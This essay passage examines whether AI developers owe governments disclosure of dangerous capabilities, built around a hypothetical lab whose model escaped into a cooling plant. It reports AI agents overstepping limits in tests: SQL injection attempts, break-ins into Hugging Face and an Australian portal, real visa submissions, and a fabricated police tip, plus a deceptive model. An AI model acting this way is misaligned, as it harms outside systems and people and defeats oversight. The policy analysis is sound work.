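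An outside organization, Transluce, uncovered the Education Department case. It found that on 17 June agents looking for school statistics had sent a department website more than 200,000 requests and tried a basic SQL injection, which hides database commands in an ordinary web request. The attempt failed, and Transluce told the department about it 100 days later. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) says the agents appeared to come from OpenAI, but Transluce would "not confidently attribute" the attempt to the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). If the agents were OpenAI's, the company either missed the attempt or knew and did not tell the department, and outsiders cannot tell which without the company's records.

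Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, according to Hoefer. It submitted 20 incomplete forms, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic informed the department on 8 October, more than four months after the application in May. The report it published the next day did not name the affected systems, according to Aydogan.

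In the Philadelphia case, almost all of the delay was in detection. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice that one of its models had sent the police a false tip, and no more than about two weeks to tell them. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but not to submit forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote to the police that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the page contained no description. A spam filter caught the message before any detective read it.

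Late detection is easier to forgive than late disclosure, but companies have a good deal of control over how soon they detect a problem. OpenAI has since written that its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and paged staff for an urgent review. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Both companies had given models internet access before they could reliably see what the models did with it. A company that monitors its models poorly can also truthfully say that it had nothing to report. Tarn could not say this, because its engineer cut the model off during the cooling-plant incident, and any delay after that would be the directors' decision.

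### What the companies can say for themselves

Several of these incidents became known only because companies searched for them. Nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), about three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews, and later found a fourth case, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes the size of the search. Anthropic also informed the State Department, which might never have connected 20 unfinished visa forms with an AI model, and the Philadelphia police, who had a message in a spam folder.

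Developers have also accepted commercial losses for safety. On 28 September, the day OpenAI published its apology to Australia, it announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model tended to deceive users. Ranking companies by how many incidents they admit would be unfair, since the company with the most reported incidents may be the one that looked hardest for them. Arnold and Llerena also warn that when reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

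The order of events weakens this defence, at least for OpenAI. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the Medicare breach before OpenAI did. Both companies' large reviews followed a scandal already in the news.

A break-in also leaves traces in the victim's logs, so if the developer keeps quiet about it, someone else may reveal it. Tarn's eight-in-ten result left no trace outside Tarn. The incidents of 2026 may therefore make companies look more candid than they would be about a capability that only they could reveal.

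### Promises to tell governments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework.

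Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several judge their risks relative to those of competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Some have weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

Promises to inform governments have similar conditions. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind says that if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" where this would help the development of safe AI. Tarn could adopt that wording, decide that its safeguards had mitigated the risk, and tell no one. Anthropic made a firmer promise in its policy of the same year, to notify a US government body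 whenever a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. But Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking ability at the time, so a company could have kept this promise and still said nothing about an attack on water controllers.

California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. But a developer can plainly break a promise to telephone a named agency within 48 hours, while it can hardly break a promise to consider doing so where appropriate.

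### What bends a company's judgement

Tarn's directors would have to apply such a promise with their own money at stake. News that the model had escaped into a cooling plant could lower the share price or frighten away investors in the company's next funding round. But directors also have a reason to disclose, since investors can sue a company that sells them shares while concealing something material. Anthropic published its report on the visa applications the same month it filed to sell shares to the public. Its lawyers may well have advised that publishing then was less risky than waiting until after the sale, though a cynic would have expected the company to wait.

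Candour can also bring lawsuits and new rules. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The White House task force issued its reporting mandate the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. These responses were reasonable, but an executive at another company could conclude that saying less is the way to avoid new rules.

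A developer can also profit from seeming dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but withheld the full version, warning that people could use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It may have been sincere, but it attracted far more attention than a routine release would have. A company whose model can break into computer systems can use that ability to advertise cyber defence to banks and armies, which gives it a reason to describe a mediocre result as alarming.

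These motives could lead Tarn to disclose one of its two secrets and hide the other. The eight-in-ten result makes the model look powerful, so Tarn's sales staff might want the Department of War to hear about it. The cooling-plant incident makes Tarn look unable to control its own product. A company that followed its commercial interest would report the capability, perhaps exaggerating it, and say nothing about the loss of control. Officials who relied on what companies volunteered would overestimate how useful the models were and underestimate how often they escaped. Fear of regulation could still lead a company to keep both secrets, particularly if it had no government customers.

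### Boards, charters and auditors

A board of directors is meant to stop managers from deciding in their own favour, but it can do so only if it knows about the problem, and even then it may not tell anyone else. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual without links to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI is better equipped than a software company to find out who a hacker works for.

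Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, warned the board in a memo that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. A company spokeswoman said his warnings did not lead to his departure and disputed his description of OpenAI's security.

Bad news can also fail to reach senior leaders, let alone the board. In 2017 engineers at Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert did not work on most of its new 737 MAX aircraft. A company review concluded that this did not affect safety and put off the repair for about three years. Boeing told the aviation regulator only after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and said its senior leaders had not known before then either. The regulator agreed that the missing alert was low-risk, but complained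 that earlier notice would have prevented confusion. AI companies are poorly protected against this kind of failure. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail a role resembling a dedicated risk executive.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This requirement would help protect Tarn's directors legally if they made an expensive disclosure, but it would not force them to make one, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a substantial holding, not the people who drink the water, can sue to enforce it. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

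Both companies have added further safeguards. Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to elect most of the directors. In 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions. A safety committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but that power would do little in a case like Tarn's, where the danger is that the company keeps the model to itself and tells nobody.

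Outside auditors can discover what managers have missed or played down, but the company usually chooses and pays them and decides what they see. Outside specialists are not always more careful, either. All four Anthropic models that reached the internet were running in tests built by the same external partner. Transluce was more independent because it worked from data on the open web and needed nobody's permission. Researchers using that method can find an agent that has attacked a public website, but not an attack that a model has carried out only on a replica inside Tarn.

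### The employee who tells

If Tarn's directors stay silent, a member of the test team may be the only person able and willing to warn the government. American law has usually protected employees who report crimes or breaches of regulation, but Tarn's silence may be neither a crime nor a breach. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in an open letter of June 2024. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, for example, lets a person give an official a trade secret in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

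Contracts have also discouraged people from speaking. In 2024 OpenAI dropped terms under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

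California's SB 53 protects employees who report some dangers even when the company has broken no law. A developer may not punish a protected employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The law does not protect employees who go to a newspaper. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to their directors at least once a quarter. This could help prevent a failure like Boeing's.

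The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Tarn's testers would qualify, but the engineer who stopped the model in the cooling plant might not, even though that engineer saw the most alarming part of what happened. The law does not cover contractors, whom developers often hire for testing.

Federal protection is narrower still. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. This would help a Tarn employee only if the company was listed and its silence had also misled investors. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the broader AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect contractors as well as employees. It would apply when a company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public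 safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. People could report to Congress as well as to a federal agency, and no employment contract could waive the protection.

Employees can be wrong, and one who goes to officials could reveal a capability that the directors had good reasons to withhold. Officials can check the claim before they act on it, which is harder once it has appeared in a newspaper. SB 53 also lets the employee choose whom to tell. A tester who shares the directors' distrust of the federal government could go to California's attorney general, whose office has no use for a way to break into foreign water systems.

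## What developers owe their own country, and which government counts

An engineer who warns California's attorney general has told a government, but not the one Tarn's directors fear will misuse the capability. Whether that is enough depends on why Tarn owes anyone a report and which officials can accept it on the country's behalf. Philosophers have argued about such duties since 399 BCE, when Socrates, sentenced to death by an Athenian jury, refused his friends' help to escape because he thought he had a duty to obey the city's laws.

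The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) treats political obligation as a moral duty to obey the law of one's state because it is the law, though stronger moral reasons can outweigh it. A duty to obey the law cannot require a report that no law demands. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh wants the term to cover more, including active steps for the country's safety. The encyclopedia calls these further duties civic duty and notes that people dispute how much civic duty anyone has. Until Congress passes a reporting law, most of what Tarn could tell Washington falls under civic duty.

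### Four reasons for loyalty

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who lives in a country tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that, by this reasoning, a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to obey the captain by staying aboard, even though he would drown if he left. A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, likewise argues that few people have ever given binding consent. Tarn's founders, however, asked a state for a charter and can move the company elsewhere. Pollman (2018), in *Corporate Disobedience*, points out that states charter corporations only for lawful purposes and that courts do not defer to directors' business judgement when directors knowingly break the law. Consent therefore binds Tarn more clearly than it binds most citizens. But the founders agreed only to follow the law, not to volunteer information.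 They also agreed to a government under a constitution, so their consent does not oblige them to obey an administration that defies the courts.

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the argument from fair play, which holds that people who benefit from others' obedience to shared rules owe them the same in return. Simmons objects that receiving a benefit differs from accepting it, and nobody can decline national defence. That objection has little force for Tarn, which seeks patents, enforceable contracts and government customers. Fair play is less helpful when competitors cheat. Suppose Congress passed Moran's reporting bill and two rivals ignored it. Hughes argues in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* that fair-play theories do not settle whether an honest firm must accept the disadvantage or may break the law too. His own answer is that a firm must obey laws that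 settle who may use which resources, even if it fails as a result, but a reporting law probably isn't one of these. Where no law applies, fairness could still require Tarn to volunteer information if it relies on warnings that other developers volunteer. Tarn would owe this to those developers, so an official's crime would not cancel the duty.

Ronald Dworkin and John Horton compare a country to a family, whose members have duties simply because they belong. The comparison gives a good reason to volunteer information, since people who smell gas tell their relatives without being asked. But it fits a company badly, because Tarn can reincorporate abroad and many of its engineers may be citizens of other countries. Abraham Singer and Amit Ron avoid this problem by treating business leaders as holders of a social office. ECGI's *business ethics is inherently political* (2026) illustrates their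 view with a Chicago mayor who gave his son a city contract and said that a father should help his son. A Tarn director who stayed silent out of duty to the shareholders would be making a similar mistake. Most defenders of the family comparison accept that people have no such duties to a state that exploits them, but a single unlawful order would hardly end those duties.

People have natural duties as moral agents, without joining or agreeing to anything. John Rawls thought that everyone must support the just institutions that apply to them. Christopher Heath Wellman starts from the duty to rescue others from serious danger when the sacrifice is reasonable, and argues that obeying a just state is each person's share of a collective rescue. Tarn can rescue people more directly by warning them. A warning takes little sacrifice and may protect thousands of people, whether or not the law requires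 one. Philosophers disagree about whether a company is a moral agent, but its directors are. These duties still hold when an administration breaks the law, because residents still need the warning, and anyone who must support just institutions should side with the courts and Congress against officials who defy them.

Simmons asks why a natural duty should tie people to their own state when another may be more just or more in need of support. Tarn has a practical reason to warn its own government, which can reach the utilities. Simmons (2019), in *Obligation, political*, describes the sceptical conclusion that most citizens, even of decent states, have no political obligations. Klosko (2004) disputes this in *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, arguing that several principles together can support obligations that none supports alone. Simmons doubts that combining unsatisfactory arguments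 produces a satisfactory one. Even if he is right and Tarn's directors have no general duty to obey the state, they still have a duty to warn people in danger, because that duty does not come from the state.

Suppose a law did require the report, and Tarn wanted to disobey on principle. In *Corporate Civil Disobedience*, Ripken (2024) argues that a company, like a person, can break a law conscientiously to expose an injustice and start a public debate. *Corporate civil disobedience* (2025), a separate article, is more skeptical because executives run many large companies much as authoritarian governments run countries. Even Ripken's argument would not excuse a company that ignored the law in secret, which Rawls would call evasion, because secret disobedience cannot start a public debate.

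### Which officials are the state

In the fourth century, the bishop John Chrysostom distinguished a ruler's office, which he thought God had ordained, from the person who held it. During the Reformation, some Protestants added that when two rulers gave conflicting commands, a Christian could obey the better one. Americans divided power among several offices, so Tarn often has a similar choice. For example, suppose its directors have evidence that White House officials would use the two flaws against a foreign city without telling Congress.

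The executive branch is best placed to protect the utilities. Tarn could tell CISA without telling the Department of War, but the president directs both, so Tarn could not rely on CISA to keep the information from the department.

A congressional committee can question officials in a closed hearing, cut off funding or propose a ban on the attack. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A member could expose a planned attack the same way. If Tarn had sent the method too, a member could also carelessly expose the flaws.

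Tarn cannot file a warning with a judge, because federal courts decide only real disputes. In 1793 the Supreme Court's justices declined to answer legal questions even from President Washington. A court can help Tarn once officials demand something from it. In 2007 Yahoo refused an order to hand over users' communications without individual warrants and challenged it before the secret court that supervises intelligence surveillance. Yahoo lost and complied after the government sought fines of $250,000 a day, but independent judges had heard its objections.

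Nearly every state enforces the federal drinking-water rules itself, so California could warn and inspect its own utilities. It could not do the same for Ohio's utilities, and it has no authority over attacks abroad. Its officials might also pass the report to the federal government.

An inspector general investigates waste and abuse inside a federal agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. An inspector general is the right person to tell if Tarn learns that an agency has misused an earlier report, but a poor choice for a new warning, because inspectors general cannot order repairs. The post is also less independent than it looks. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

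Tarn could therefore tell CISA about the danger, tell two committees about the capability and its suspicions, and keep the model from the Department of War. The state would still be informed, even though one department was denied the model. But a confidential letter to a friendly senator with no relevant committee seat would let Tarn claim to have told the government while making sure that nothing happened. The recipients have to include somebody who can protect the utilities and somebody who can restrain the officials Tarn distrusts.

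### The same discovery in Beijing

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing gets the same eight successes in ten. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax announced something close to this. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that MiniMax's new model, M4, broke modern cryptographic schemes, found serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and said it would provide them only to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions".

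Chinese officials have wide powers to ask for such capabilities. The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work and keep its secrets. Intelligence officers may require assistance, enter restricted places, question people, examine files and requisition communications equipment. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution. The law also requires officers to respect human rights and lets people complain about abuses. But Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, points out that the law does not define intelligence work, states no right to refuse, and provides no way to suspend an improper demand while someone challenges it. These powers could also apply to Tarn if it had an office in China. The US National Counterintelligence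 and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese security laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies to help the intelligence services.

China's AI rules require less than this might suggest. Since 2023, companies have had to register public AI services that could influence opinion and pass a security assessment that deals mostly with content. A national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued in September 2025 sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describe how to prevent, detect, contain and recover from them. The separate AI Safety Governance Framework warns about weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the framework's third version, published in September 2026, extends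 to AI agents and open-source models.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks, which they had not yet done. Compliance Week likewise describes the disclosure of advanced cyber capabilities as a possible addition to what companies already file. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count of 857 releases by nine companies, of which 31 had a published safety result, though the companies may have tested others privately. The Beijing laboratory therefore has about as little formal duty to volunteer its result as Tarn has, but the two countries differ much more in what happens once officials ask.

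| Position | What changes in Beijing | What its supporters have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Tell an elected government everything | Voters cannot replace the national leaders, so the argument from democratic authority fails, but officials can still organise repairs | The laboratory should still help Chinese utilities, even if it owes their rulers nothing more |
| Inform the government but refuse some uses | Officials who learn of the model can demand it, and the laboratory cannot count on a court to stop them | Informing may amount to supplying, so the laboratory may have to choose between reporting and refusing |
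| Keep the capability secret | The reasons for distrust are stronger, but so are the powers to search | If American courts could no longer restrain officials, Tarn could stay silent too |
| Report through protected channels | No recipient is independent of the Communist Party | A limit on use is worth only as much as the people able to enforce it, in Washington as well |

Anyone who would praise the Beijing laboratory for silence and condemn Tarn for it needs a better reason than nationality. The two governments' records of attacking infrastructure do not justify the distinction. Stuxnet, the best-known sabotage of industrial controllers, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly American and Israeli work. In 2024 American agencies said Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of water and energy companies to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. American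 elections are a better reason to treat the two cases differently, but voters cannot punish an attack they never hear about, and the people in the foreign city have no vote.

The most important difference between countries is whether a developer can inform officials and then refuse them. A developer in Beijing may be able to refuse only by staying silent, whereas Tarn can report its result, decline to supply the model, sue, and explain itself to Congress and the press. Anthropic suffered heavily for a refusal and lost one of its two court cases, but it kept its model and its executives stayed free. A critic who relies on this difference must accept that it can shrink. If American officials began seizing models in defiance of court orders, Tarn would have the same excuse for silence. It is fairer to set the conditions before naming the country, by asking whether a court can halt a demand before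 the company complies and whether officials obey when they lose.

This excuses less than it seems to. Chinese cities use the same controllers to supply drinking water, so their residents need the fix as much as Tarn's neighbours do. The laboratory may be unable to arrange a fix quietly, because a manufacturer that sells in China may have to report the flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. A powerful company may also do more good by refusing openly. An essay in Scroll.in argues that companies that give in to autocrats make it harder for universities and law firms to resist, and excuses only those whose resistance would be futile.

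### Warning people abroad

Tarn owes foreign governments no obedience except where it operates under their laws, as it may in Europe. But a duty to rescue people also applies abroad, so Tarn owes foreign utilities a warning and a fix. It can provide both without handing over the attack.

American intelligence agencies already accept a similar duty. A 2015 directive requires an agency that learns of a specific plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people to warn the intended victims, including foreigners, unless an exception applies, such as the need to protect a source. American officials warned Iran before the Islamic State group bombed Kerman in January 2024, and Russia before the attack on a Moscow concert hall that March. If the government can warn its adversaries of attacks, Tarn is hardly disloyal to it for letting a Chinese or Iranian waterworks install a repair.

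Tarn would do better to tell CISA and the manufacturer first, ask CISA to alert its allied counterparts, and approach them directly if CISA delays. If it distrusts Washington, it may be tempted to go first to Britain's AI Security Institute and hope that British officials would protect everyone. But American utilities would then have to wait for a warning from abroad, and Tarn could not count on keeping its findings from the NSA, since Britain and the United States share intelligence closely. American export rules restrict some hacking tools but make an exception for disclosing flaws so that others can fix them.

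The duty is stricter when the developer's own model caused the damage. After OpenAI's model broke into the Australian portal, OpenAI had a duty to notify Australia because it was responsible for the break-in, regardless of what it owed the United States.

### Fuchs and Hall

People readily admire scientists who withhold a weapon from a government they despise. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) wrote that Germany's wartime physicists "betrayed their government but served humanity well". The history behind that sentence is doubtful, as Heisenberg's case shows, but the judgement is common. In the same publication, the Federation was much harsher on Western physicists who distrusted their own side and gave bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, calling them "arrogators" because they had claimed a decision that belonged to others.

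Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he worked at Los Alamos, the American atomic bomb laboratory, from 1944 as part of the British delegation and passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. He took no money for it, turning down $1,500 from his courier. In his confession, he said that he had had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and had believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight to the death. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, and he served nine.

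Theodore Hall, an American, was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944*, he later wrote that he had feared an American monopoly on atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. He had planned "a very limited contact", to tell them only that the bomb project existed. Instead he wrote a description of implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core until it detonates, and a college friend carried it to a Soviet officer. The Nuclear Museum says that he continued to pass on information after the war. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

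Hall's original plan to tell the Soviets that the bomb existed was not unusual. Martin Deutsch, another Los Alamos physicist, told the Federation of American Scientists that most people at the laboratory thought somebody should do so. But Hall was acting in secret, so no colleague could object when he went further and revealed how the bomb worked.

Defenders of the two men say the pair made the world safer. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) presents the journalist David Lindorff's case that they ended a dangerous monopoly on the bomb and helped create the balance of fear that kept either side from using it. The danger they saw was real enough. In 1949 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote in his diary that a leading member of Congress, in effect, wanted to destroy the Soviet Union before it could attack.

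Robert Serber, who had also worked at Los Alamos, replied that people with such fears "did not understand America". The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to start a preventive war. By some estimates, the spies saved the Soviet programme about two years. Lindorff could answer that nobody knows what Washington would have done with two more years and many more bombs. But the spies could not know what Stalin would do with the bomb either, and no Soviet court or voter could stop him from using it. The spies may also have sped up the arms race they feared. Truman ordered continued work on the hydrogen bomb four days after Fuchs signed his confession, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks the news about Fuchs may have made that decision politically inevitable.

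Fuchs had less excuse than most people for betraying his government. He had sworn allegiance when he became a British subject in 1942, and even Simmons accepts that such an explicit commitment can create obligations. After the war he began to doubt Soviet policy, but by then he could not take the design back. If Tarn stays silent and later decides that it misjudged its officials, it can still tell them, though perhaps too late to help every utility.

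Keeping a model secret from the government can still make it easier to justify something worse. Suppose an engineer at Tarn accepts the directors' view that the US government would misuse the model, and concludes that China should have a copy to restore the balance. The directors decided for themselves to keep the model secret from their government, so they will find it awkward to tell her that she may not decide for herself to share it. They can answer that withholding the model from the US government leaves one fewer government able to use it, while sending it to China adds one.
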